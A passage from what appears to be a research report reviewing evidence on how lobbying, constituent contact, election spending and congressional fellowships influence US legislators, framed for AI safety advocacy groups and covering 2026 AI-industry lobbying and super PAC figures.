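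The donors had not necessarily given to the representative they wanted to see, and offices could not tell from the emails whom the donors had supported. An office might have hoped for a contribution or feared that the donors would give to an opponent. It might also have assumed that donors know more about politics, or that a group mentioning its donors is more serious about the bill.

Better meetings did not noticeably change what offices did. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the experiment, in equal proportions from the two groups, and some of them had never answered the request. With so few cosponsors, the experiment could not have detected a modest effect, but the finding is still a reason not to count meetings as results.

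Laboratory experiments have had slightly different results. Porter Magee describes two, the first by Michelle Chin and two colleagues and the second by Chin alone, in which congressional staff filled a mock schedule from a pile of requests. Being a constituent helped, but a connection to a political action committee did not. In the second experiment, large donors seemed to do a little better than small ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Unlike the schedulers in Kalla and Broockman's experiment, who did not know they were in one, aides in a laboratory know they are being watched, which gives them a reason to put voters first.

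The results for constituents are encouraging for an AI safety group. Two emails and no telephone calls were enough to get ordinary voters a meeting with a legislative assistant, a district director or someone more senior in 31% of offices. The group would want to meet the legislative assistant anyway. Meeting more senior staff may require donors, a trusted introduction, or an aide who thinks the subject is worth the chief of staff's time.

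Offices may also favour some people because of their race. In an experiment by Butler and Broockman, summarised by Porter Magee, state legislators answered 60.5% of emails about registering to vote when the sender was called Jake Mueller and 55.3% when he was called DeShawn Jackson.

### Research help and the wording of bills

Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, report the experiment closest to a policy group's work in Washington over several months. They studied 96 congressional offices in 2019 and randomly chose some for a programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. A trained organiser asked staff in each chosen office what they were working on in child and family policy and what they needed to know, then introduced them to a team of suitable researchers. The researchers could write a fact sheet, speak at a briefing, testify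 or comment on draft text. The other offices received only publicly available research material. Legislative assistants were the largest group of staff taking part.

In the six months after the programme began, the offices introduced 405 bills and resolutions on children and families, which the researchers searched for references to research. Compared with the control group, 23% more of the offices in the programme introduced a bill that referred to research, and 21% fewer introduced one that did not. Offices in the programme were no more likely to introduce a bill on the subject overall. Their staff also rated research about 7% more highly as a way to understand issues, but no more highly as a direct guide to policy or as a way to support an argument.

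So outsiders can apparently change what a congressional office writes, within months and mostly through junior staff. The change was modest, though. A bill counted if it called for a new study, so an office could count as a success by adding a paragraph that orders a federal agency to write a report. The researchers were also testing a programme they had developed. In *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Crowley and Scott report that federal behavioural health bills citing scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law as those that did not. But this may be because better-staffed offices both cite more evidence and pass more bills.

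The programme asked offices what they wanted and avoided lobbying. A group that wants compulsory audits cannot offer quite the same service, and the office will know that. The group could still answer an aide's questions about a bill the member has already chosen to write, which is the kind of help it should give under the subsidy theory.

Some of the same researchers later tried a cheaper method on a much larger scale (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*). During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, they emailed research summaries to 3,034 state legislators on health committees and to their staff. Another 1,016 legislators received nothing. Each email was a short note from a researcher, with a link to a one- or two-page fact sheet and an offer to answer questions. An office could receive up to 75 emails.

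Legislators who got the emails wrote 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that used the language of research. They used more technical terms and referred to more research concepts, but wrote 31% fewer posts about producing or sharing new knowledge. This is a better result than the colleges got from email. The researchers chose subjects that legislative staff were already asking about, kept writing for a year, and did not ask for endorsements. But a legislator can use the vocabulary of research to defend any policy, so the posts do not show a change of position.

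### Experiments about AI

In one of two state-legislature experiments that involved AI directly, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story about a person affected by AI, some offered expert information, and some only described the organisation. Legislators engaged more with the first two kinds, for instance by following links to further material, and stories did about as well as expertise. That result should somewhat reassure advocates who worry that an anecdote will seem unserious. However, following a link is a much smaller commitment than cosponsoring a bill, and the emails did not ask legislators to accept that AI could cause a catastrophe.

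Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators can tell when a constituent's email was written by a machine. In 2020 they sent state legislators tens of thousands of emails on several political issues, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for the GPT-3 emails. GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, so legislators probably can't tell the difference by reading now. They may have become more suspicious of email in general since 2020, which the experiment could not measure. A reply also doesn't show that the email influenced anyone.

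### The results side by side

Effects below are in percentage points unless marked as relative changes, and brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Who contacted whom, and how | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp and colleagues, 2016 | Citizen advocate briefed state legislators in person | Cosponsorship | −1.2 (−5 to +3) |
| Same experiment | Caucus staffer briefed state legislators in person | Cosponsorship | +4.0 (−2 to +10) |
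| Same researchers, 2016–2018 | College lobbyists emailed state legislators | Supportive tweets | −1.4, −0.9 and 0, none distinguishable from zero |
| Zelizer | Caucus intern briefed state legislators in person | Cosponsorship | +5.0 (+1.6 to +8.4) |
| Grose and colleagues | Lobbying firm met California legislators or aides | Public support | Restaurant: +12 or more than +25. Office: none |
| Yan | Interest group employee telephoned state legislators | Support for a bill | None |
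| Bergan and Cole | Constituents telephoned Michigan legislators | Vote on a bill | About +12 |
| Bergan | Supporters emailed New Hampshire legislators | Two votes | Positive |
| Kalla and Broockman | Advocacy group emailed US House offices, mentioning donors | Meeting with the member or a senior aide | +13 |
| Crowley and colleagues | Researchers worked with congressional staff for months | Introducing a bill with research language | 23% more offices |
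| Scott and colleagues | Researchers emailed state legislators and staff for a year | Posts with research language | 24% more posts |
| Schiff and Schiff | Think tank emailed state legislators about AI | Engagement with the material | Stories about equal to expert information |
| Kreps and Kriner | Emails by students or GPT-3 to state legislators | Replies | Under 2 points fewer for GPT-3 |

Contact from constituents has the best record of influencing votes. Lobbyists who brought facts to a large number of legislators have the worst, although lobbying in a restaurant was an exception. People who seemed to want nothing did somewhat better than the lobbyists. This ranking is a reasonable guess that a few more trials could change, because the experiments differ in place, subject and outcome as well as in the messenger.

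### What carries over to Congress

Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would move US senators on a prominent issue such as health insurance. He thinks policy research may matter only on broadly supported bills and among legislators with little staff. The legislators in his study read the briefing papers themselves. In Congress, an aide would hear the briefing and decide whether to pass it on, so even a good argument might not reach the member.

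AI was a more obscure subject in 2023 than it is now, after the incidents and elections of 2026. A member who had never thought about frontier models might then have responded to a few calls as Michigan's legislators did. Members who have since taken a public position will be harder to persuade. Opposition matters too, because an office that hears from an AI safety group may also hear from an AI company, whereas nobody else was lobbying on the southern state's veterans' bills in 2016.

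The experiments also provide little evidence about relationships that last for years. All three lobbyists who worked with Camp and his co-authors already had good connections in their legislatures, both with the legislators they contacted and with the control group. The researchers therefore measured the value of one more message to people who already knew the sender. Long acquaintance might matter a great deal, but the comparison would not show it. To test this properly, a group would have to befriend a random half of offices and ignore the rest for several years, while aides kept leaving both halves.

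Congress is also small, which makes modest effects hard to detect. Suppose an AI group briefs a random half of the House's 435 members on one bill that 10% of members would cosponsor anyway. The experiment would reliably detect only an increase of about eight percentage points or more. An increase of five points, like the one Zelizer found, would bring the group about eleven more cosponsors, but the researchers would probably find no statistically significant effect. Zelizer addressed this problem by using 16 bills at once, which a group with several proposals could also do.

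Random assignment is least practical for the people lobbyists most need to reach. The college's lobbyist kept a handful of party leaders out of the experiments because he needed to be sure of contacting them. Zelizer left out party leaders too, though he included committee chairs. An AI group with a bill before the Energy and Commerce Committee will not decide at random whether to call the chair's counsel.

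Nearly all of these experiments also began after the bill had been written. Camp and his co-authors acknowledge that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when offices choose their priorities and draft or amend the text. The subsidy theory predicts the same. Among these experiments, only Crowley and Scott's examined legislative text. They counted references to research but did not assess whether a provision had become stronger or weaker.

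An advocacy group could test its influence on the text of bills by randomizing which proposals it promotes instead of which offices it contacts. If it had forty small amendments that it liked about equally, it could take a random twenty to committee staff, hold back the rest, and count how many from each set appeared in the bill. Some of those held back would probably appear anyway because other people had the same idea, and counting them would show how often such amendments get in without the group's help. The group would have to accept losing some good amendments. It could not learn much this way about its one or two most important demands, such as compulsory audits, because it would never agree to leave those to chance.

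## Lobbying records and what they show about outcomes

The field experiments mostly tested a few messages about minor state bills. Lobbying records cover federal bills, including some that companies spend millions lobbying on. But companies and advocacy groups choose which bills to lobby on, so researchers can't learn what lobbying achieves just by comparing lobbied bills with the rest.

### What a federal filing contains

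ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists the filings on behalf of the small group that Green-Lowe ran. The filings name four lobbyists, three of whom had once worked in Congress. They say that the group lobbied the House, but describe the subject only as issues related to AI and technology. They don't show which offices the lobbyists visited, what they asked for or how the offices responded.

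Large companies often give more detail. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) lists what they reported for July to September. Anthropic reported lobbying on the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, and a bill that would make data centre developers pay for the electricity their centres use. OpenAI reported lobbying on copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information.

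A company that lists a subject in a lobbying filing may be for or against any particular provision, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) accuses Meta of trying to add a clause to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry immunity from child safety and privacy claims. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, so it is not a neutral source. But if its accusation is right, Meta's filing could look much like that of a company that wanted the bill to pass unchanged.

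The sums are also easy to misread. A filing gives one total for everything a company lobbied on, so Apple's record $3.1 million for the third quarter of 2026 covers tariffs and chip manufacturing as well as children's safety online. Companies can also choose between definitions of lobbying. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Nvidia uses the tax code's definition, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's. The tax code's definition includes state legislation and appeals to the public, so Nvidia's figure may include work that the other two leave out.

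It is easy to count the same money twice. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put the three companies' spending in that quarter at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million. POGO probably added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported, which a company's own total should already include. Infobae attributes the gap to different definitions, but those would not change the sum of the numbers filed. It is also possible to miss money, since some organisations file under more than one name. In the second quarter of 2025, OpenAI's company reported $620,000 and its nonprofit parent another $150,000, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025).

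Most advertising does not appear in these filings because the lobbying law does not count appeals to the public. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that an industry group, Build American AI, had announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws. That is more than any AI company spends on registered lobbying in a quarter.

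### Lobbying budgets in 2026

By Issue One's count, eleven large technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. Between April and June, Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $5.3 million and Microsoft about $3 million. Meta spent the most, and led the large technology companies again in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

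| Company | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

Four years earlier, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its main lobbying subjects in the second quarter included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

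Together with Alphabet and Microsoft, these four companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, including 111 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. Issue One's *Reeling from Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 for the six companies in the first quarter. Many of these lobbyists also work on other subjects or for other clients, and 31 belonged to outside firms that represented at least two of the six. About one in four federal lobbyists now works on AI, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026).

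Reliable figures for the safety groups are harder to find. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* puts that group's 2025 federal lobbying at about $420,000, but the site's automated check could not verify the number. The total combines $310,000 of in-house spending with a $110,000 fee for an outside firm, so it may count the fee twice. Even if the $420,000 is right, Anthropic spent five times that in a single quarter of 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation also files reports, but according to Legis1, its latest filing lists broad subjects and no particular bills.

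These filings understate what safety groups do, because volunteers don't register and a charity's general briefings on AI may not count as lobbying. Even so, the filings suggest that companies can offer congressional offices far more of the research and drafting help that matters under the subsidy theory. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress. A small safety group has to choose which of these bills to follow, while a company with dozens of lobbyists can follow them all.

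### Election money and pledges

Both sides in the dispute over AI regulation spend far more on elections than the AI companies do on lobbying. Much of the election money passes through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) and WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describe their funders and goals. The totals for the two largest networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

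| Group | Main backers | Stated aim | Spending in the 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | One light federal law that overrides state AI laws | At least $54 million |
| Public First | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other supporters of AI safety | Binding rules for frontier AI, with support from both parties | More than $63 million |
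| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry workers and teachers' unions | Stronger AI rules, and making the industry's money harmful to candidates | $1.2 million planned for the general election |
| Meta's super PACs | Meta | Electing supporters of AI innovation | $65 million planned |

The figure for Guardrails Alliance comes from Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, and the one for Meta from Sludge.

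Election records give lower totals. Gage counts $27.9 million from Leading the Future and its allies, and $44.4 million from super PACs that favour stricter rules. Part of the difference may be due to how Leading the Future paid for its work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

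Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is roughly true of registered lobbying if one leaves out Anthropic, but wrong about elections. Gage says Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, although *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the use of its donations for elections. Anthropic also sells frontier models, and Space Daily reported that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of spreading fear to get rules that suited it. Safety groups may therefore gain a rich ally whose interests only partly match theirs.

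Congressional staff may connect this money with the advocates who visit them. Brad Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a co-founder of Public First. An aide who meets his lobbyists may wonder what Public First will do in the next election, even if nobody mentions it. If the office then supports a bill, an outsider can't easily tell whether it did so because of the argument or the money.

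Some groups ask candidates directly for commitments. Gold's *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (2026) reports that Guardrails Action warned politicians in an October 2026 letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. The AI Pact, a pledge with funding from a progressive political action committee, has five promises, including mandatory safety reviews of AI models, a dividend for workers, and a right to sue over harm from AI. In Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), a coalition asked Democrats by name to reject Leading the Future's endorsement. On the other side, Innovation Council Action, which Sacks supports, planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

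A signed pledge is a public commitment that an advocate can later remind an office about. But it usually covers a principle, such as safety reviews, so the member can still disagree with any particular bill.

Election money can also work as a threat. By September 2026, some advisers were privately telling Democrats in close races to avoid talking about AI regulation in case the industry spent heavily against them, according to a Politico report summarised by Common Dreams. Sledge found that the two big networks had recently spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, in a New York primary that he lost. If a candidate drops a subject out of fear, the super PAC may never need to spend anything in that race, and the effect would not appear in spending records.

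However, campaign spending does not reliably win a politician's agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds in Florida, but he then publicly supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

### Whether the better-funded side wins

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied this question across 98 federal issues in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They sampled lobbyists from federal disclosure reports and asked each one about the issue they had worked on most recently. The resulting sample included obscure disputes as well as famous ones, and issues that never came to a vote. They followed each issue for up to four years.

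On about 60% of the issues, policy had not changed by the end. When it did change, it usually changed substantially. The side with more money for lobbying or campaigns got what it wanted only about half the time. A side with senior officials as allies did considerably better.

The weak result for money has two likely explanations. Wealthy groups often end up on both sides of an issue, as OpenAI's investors and Anthropic have over state AI laws. Existing policy also reflects past lobbying, so a powerful industry may only need to preserve it. A company that opposes federal regulation of frontier AI wins whenever Congress does nothing. On preemption, however, the industry needs a new law, and the safety groups can win by blocking it. Legis1 notes that Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025. By this reasoning, blocking preemption was easier for the safety groups than passing an audit law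 would be, so that success is weak evidence that they could pass one.

Kang (2016) estimated the effect of lobbying more directly in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*. She collected every energy bill from the Congress of 2007 and 2008, along with records of the energy industry's lobbying. Lobbying spending had a statistically significant but very small effect on whether a policy became law. The average return on that spending was still more than 130%, because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

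Lobbying can be profitable even when it is very unlikely to change the outcome, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a tax credit would bring a company $500 million, and $200,000 of lobbying raises the credit's chance of passing from 5% to 5.1%. The lobbying will almost certainly not change the outcome, but it adds $500,000 to the company's expected gain from the credit, two and a half times what the lobbying cost.

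Green-Lowe defended his budget with a similar argument, that a small chance of preventing a catastrophe was worth paying for. But an energy company can pay for lobbying out of the profits it expects, while a safety group must find donors to pay for a benefit that goes to everyone. Kang's estimate also depends on a model in which companies set their spending by weighing its cost against their likely gain, so it would be less reliable if they lobby out of habit or because their rivals do.

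Lobbying records in some states include which side each group took on a bill, which federal filings leave out. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) uses such records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. Groups' positions predicted what happened to a bill, most strongly when the groups opposed it. Lobbying did not seem to win votes on the committees responsible for the bills, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda.

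If Congress works the same way, the most important conversation is with the chair's staff before a markup, and a study of votes alone will miss it. Opponents of a bill also have an easier job, since they need to stop it only once.

Garlick (2022), in *Interest group lobbying and partisan polarization in the United States*, matched lobbying records to votes on individual bills and found that the parties were more divided on bills that more non-profit groups had lobbied on. Non-profits may push the parties apart by campaigning in public, or bills on divisive subjects, such as guns or abortion, may attract more non-profits. The correlation alone doesn't rule out the first explanation, which would be more troubling for safety groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI US.

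### Why lobbied bills differ from the rest

Lobbyists have limited time and tend to spend it where the outcome is in doubt. In a hypothetical set of 100 AI bills, 20 have a 30% chance of passing and 80 have a 1% chance. A safety group supports 15 of the likelier bills and five of the others, but its lobbying has no effect. On average, 23% of the bills it supported will still pass, compared with 3% of the rest. Comparing these two figures would wrongly suggest that the group's support made bills eight times as likely to pass.

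The same habit can hide a real effect. Suppose a company opposes only the bills that worry it, each of which has a 60% chance of passing, and ignores bills with a 5% chance. If its lobbying cuts the 60% chance to 40%, the bills it opposed will still pass eight times as often as the ones it ignored, so its lobbying will appear to have helped them.

Butler and Miller found that bills were more likely to fail when groups opposed them, even though groups tend to oppose the bills most likely to pass. The effect of opposition could therefore be larger than it looks. But groups also oppose bills because they are expensive or badly written, and legislators may reject those bills for the same reasons, regardless of lobbying. That would make opposition look more powerful than it is, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

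Election results have the same problem. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future had chosen many candidates in safe seats, so its better record is weak evidence of what its money achieved.

Researchers can reduce the bias by comparing bills that had similar prospects before the lobbying began. They might match bills by committee, the sponsor's seniority and the number of early cosponsors from the other party. A lobbyist will still know things that are not in the data, such as the chair's private promise of a markup.

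### Lobbyists' wording in bills

Researchers can check whether a lobbyist's words ended up in a bill, instead of whether the bill passed. *Buying Amendments?* (McKay, 2020) used text-matching software to compare lobbyists' written requests to the Senate Finance Committee on the 2009 health reform with the amendments that committee members proposed. Some amendments closely followed the requests, and senators were more likely to propose what a lobbyist wanted if that lobbyist had helped raise money for them.

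That is better evidence for the exchange theory than studies of votes usually provide. Few people notice a small amendment, so a senator risks little by offering one as a favour. But the evidence fits the subsidy theory almost as well, because lobbyists give money to their allies and also write text for them. The senators filed 564 amendments and the committee adopted only a small share, so many of the lobbyists who got an amendment proposed did not get it adopted.

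State legislators often copy bills from interest groups. *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, found more than 10,000 bills from an eight-year period that were copied almost entirely from model legislation, and more than 2,100 of them became law. Hertel-Fernandez, who also worked on the survey of congressional aides, studied model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that brings companies and conservative legislators together. He found that legislators with less experience and less help from staff relied more on these model bills.

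Members of Congress have larger staffs and professional drafters, so they should need ready-made bills less. AI may be an exception because it is technical and many offices know little about it. A model bill from a safety group or an AI company could therefore be useful to them.

One federal case is unusually well documented. The Dodd-Frank law of 2010, which Green-Lowe cited as an example of what Congress can do after a crisis, required banks to move some of their derivatives trading into separate businesses without government backing. In 2013 a House committee approved a bill to remove most of that requirement. Lipton and Protess obtained emails showing that more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected recommendations from the bank Citigroup (*Banks' Lobbyists Help in Drafting Financial Bills*, The New York Times, 2013). Two important paragraphs matched Citigroup's text almost word for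 word.

The House passed the bill that October with votes from both parties, but the Senate did not take it up. In December 2014 negotiators put the measure into a must-pass spending bill, and it became law.

Citigroup plainly wrote much of the text, but it is less clear whether the bank changed the policy, because many members and some financial regulators already disliked the original rule. Congress might have weakened the rule without Citigroup's help, though probably with different exemptions. The bank also had advantages that a safety group would lack, including allies in both parties and an industry that wanted the same thing.

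The case also weakens Green-Lowe's argument that laws last. Congress left Dodd-Frank in place, but within five years it removed most of one of the law's requirements, by a route that gave opponents little chance to stop it. An AI company could try to narrow an audit law in the same way once public attention had moved on, so advocates would need the money and contacts to defend the law for years after it passed.

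## Staff careers, fellowships and influence from inside the office

Outside groups can also try to influence an office through the people who work there. Companies hire former aides as lobbyists because those aides know whom to call. Since 2022, donors worried about AI catastrophe have paid for experts to join congressional staffs. Both the companies and the donors assume that it matters who the staff are. But members choose their aides, direct their work and can fire them, so a different aide might do much the same thing.

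### Whether aides change what members do

Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, studied aides who moved from one House office to another. If aides bring contacts, habits and opinions from their old jobs, the new office should become more like the old one. Using employment records from 1993 to 2010, they treated two members as linked if both had employed the same senior aide, such as a chief of staff or legislative director, in the current Congress or the previous two. They then repeated the analysis including policy aides, such as legislative assistants.

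Only 12% of senior and policy aides held such jobs with more than one House member. Fewer than 50 of the 12,938 worked for members of both parties, so whatever aides bring from one office to another stays almost entirely within one party.

The researchers compared linked members on two measures. The first was a legislative effectiveness score, which reflects how many bills a member sponsors, how important they are and how far they get. The average score is about 1. The second was the member's position on a liberal-to-conservative scale, calculated from recorded votes. The model for both is

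*y* = *Xβ* + *ρWy* + *ε*

*y* is the members' scores, *X* contains other likely influences, such as party and seniority, *β* is the size of those influences, and *ε* is what remains unexplained. *Wy* is the average score of each member's linked colleagues, and *ρ* measures how closely members' scores resemble those of their linked colleagues after allowing for everything in *X*. The table gives the estimates of *ρ*, with 95% intervals in brackets.

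| What the two offices share | Effectiveness | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Senior aides | 0.043 (0.010 to 0.096) | −0.003 (−0.029 to 0.020) |
| Senior or policy aides | 0.013 (−0.015 to 0.037) | 0.028 (0.013 to 0.047) |
| Junior office staff | −0.016 (−0.070 to 0.027) | 0.006 (−0.016 to 0.067) |
| Senior aides who have not yet moved | 0.027 (−0.033 to 0.071) | Not tested |

Members who shared senior aides were more alike in how much they got done, and members who shared senior or policy aides voted slightly more alike. The aides may not have caused this, since a member who is good at passing bills may hire from similar offices. The last two rows of the table show tests for that.

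One test looked at junior office staff, who have little say over bills. If members resembled each other only because like-minded people found each other, members who shared junior staff should have resembled each other too, and they did not. The other test looked at senior aides before they moved from one office to another. An aide cannot influence an office before arriving, so any resemblance between the two offices at that stage must have another cause.

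The second test is less reassuring. The estimate for future moves is more than half the size of the main one, and its interval includes 0.043. In the 2003–2004 Congress, where the main result was strongest at 0.193, the estimate for future moves was higher, at 0.215. Montgomery and Nyhan accept that they cannot rule out that members hire staff from the offices of members who are already similar to them. They could not run this test on votes, because members' voting positions hardly change from one Congress to the next. In the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, legislators who shared personal staff did not consistently vote more alike.

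Even at face value, the effects are small. Committee chairs score about two points higher on effectiveness than otherwise similar members, while a member whose only linked colleague became a chair would gain less than a tenth of a point. Party, district and a few personal characteristics explain about 90% of the differences in voting, so an aide has little room to turn an opponent of AI regulation into a supporter.

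An aide might have more influence on a technical subject if the member has no firm opinion on it. Montgomery and Nyhan tried to study aides by specialty, but found only a handful of links per Congress. They also left out committee staff, who write most of the important text.

### What a connection is worth

Lobbying firms pay for connections in Congress. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied former congressional aides who worked as lobbyists between 1998 and 2008. Former aides may earn more because they are talented or understand procedure, so the study looked at what happened when a lobbyist's old boss left Congress, which removes a contact but doesn't change the lobbyist's ability.

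When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 24%, compared with lobbyists whose former bosses were from the same party and chamber and still serving. The drop was about $182,000 a year for a typical former aide. This is revenue from contracts the lobbyist worked on, often with colleagues, and not the lobbyist's own pay. Revenue did not decline before the senator left, but it dropped within six months afterward and was still about 20% lower three years later.

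The loss depended on the senator's power. Lobbyists lost 36% if the senator had been on the Finance Committee and 31% if on Appropriations. Those whose senators had served on neither lost no measurable amount. A House member's departure had a small and statistically insignificant effect on average, but former aides to members of Ways and Means, the House's tax-writing committee, lost 35%.

Blanes i Vidal and colleagues think these results favour theories of lobbying based on connections over the subsidy theory. That goes a little too far, because a lobbyist who wants to help an allied senator also needs the senator's trust, and also loses that relationship when the senator retires. The researchers also had no evidence that clients got better laws for their money.

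Other lobbying data also show that clients pay more for expertise. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) found that clients paid 8% to 10% more for work involving a lobbyist connected to a politician who dealt with the issue, and 3% to 5% more if the team included a specialist in it. They counted lobbyists as connected to politicians whose campaigns they had donated to. When politicians moved to new committees, connected lobbyists tended to start working on the new subjects too, but only if they belonged to the same party as the politician.

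Specialists had one advantage, in reaching across party lines. About 26% of the specialists connected to a politician came from the other party, compared with about 17% of the generalists. This fits the argument that an adviser with the opposite bias is worth hearing, and suggests that expertise in AI could help an advocate get into offices where a party loyalist would struggle. But expertise did not become more valuable when Congress took up a subject. Instead, generalists started lobbying on it, which may partly explain why so many lobbyists now work on AI.

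Former aides who become lobbyists may benefit more from knowing other aides than from knowing the member they worked for. In *Cashing In On Connections*, McCrain counted each lobbyist's former congressional office colleagues who still worked in Congress. Having 128 such contacts instead of 70 predicted $155,000 more in annual revenue. The published version, *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018), concludes that these ties are the main reason former aides are worth more as lobbyists. Aides who serve longer also have more former colleagues, so some of the premium may reflect experience. But McCrain's explanation fits the Senate results, because when a senator leaves, the senator's staff lose their jobs too.

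Green-Lowe's small group also hired lobbyists who had worked in Congress. If McCrain is right, such lobbyists become less valuable each year as their former colleagues leave, and House staff leave quickly.

The prospect of a lobbying job may also affect aides while they still work in Congress. *Exit Strategy*, a study of congressional careers, found that members who employed future lobbyists sponsored more bills, especially on health and commerce, and gave lobbying firms more access. The increase in bills was largest in the aide's last term. Talented aides might produce more bills and get better job offers anyway, so the pattern does not prove that they were trying to impress future employers. Still, an aide who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and safety groups have far fewer jobs to offer.

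Congress limited this kind of move in 2007. Aides who earn at least 75% of a member's salary may not lobby their former employers for a year. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that after the law passed, staff salaries bunched just below the threshold. Most legislative assistants earn too little for the ban to affect them.

Lobbying firms also benefit when their employees go into government. Between 2001 and 2020, a firm that gained a connection this way earned about 36%, or $320,000, more a year. A charity that places experts in congressional offices has no lobbying clients, but its donors may have views on what Congress should do.

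### How a fellowship works

Most congressional fellowships last a year or two and cost the office little or nothing. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has long sent scientists to Congress. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, focuses on AI and biotechnology.

Horizon's fellows take ten weeks of part-time online training, then interview with congressional offices, committees, federal agencies and think tanks. Most get several offers, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Horizon pays their salary and benefits, while the host supervises them and decides what they work on. Salaries range from $78,000 to more than $190,000, according to a 2026 Horizon notice. Few House offices could afford a policy aide at the top of that range.

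There seems to be no public count of the fellows who have worked on AI in Congress. AAAS sent a special group of six AI experts to Congress in 2023. The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, including those at agencies and think tanks, according to its early 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. By late 2025, it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

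Some fellows stay in policy after their fellowships end. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow permanently, and Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, reports that everyone who had finished the fellowship remained in policy or public service. People who apply for a policy fellowship probably want a policy career already, so Horizon can't be credited with all of these careers.

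The Foundation for American Innovation, where Samuel Hammond works, instead trains people who already have jobs in Congress or the administration through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, according to Transformer. Hammond thinks technical talent is especially scarce on the right. Training existing staff avoids the awkwardness of paying someone else's employee, but it doesn't give a busy office an extra staff member.

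### Two fellows in the Senate

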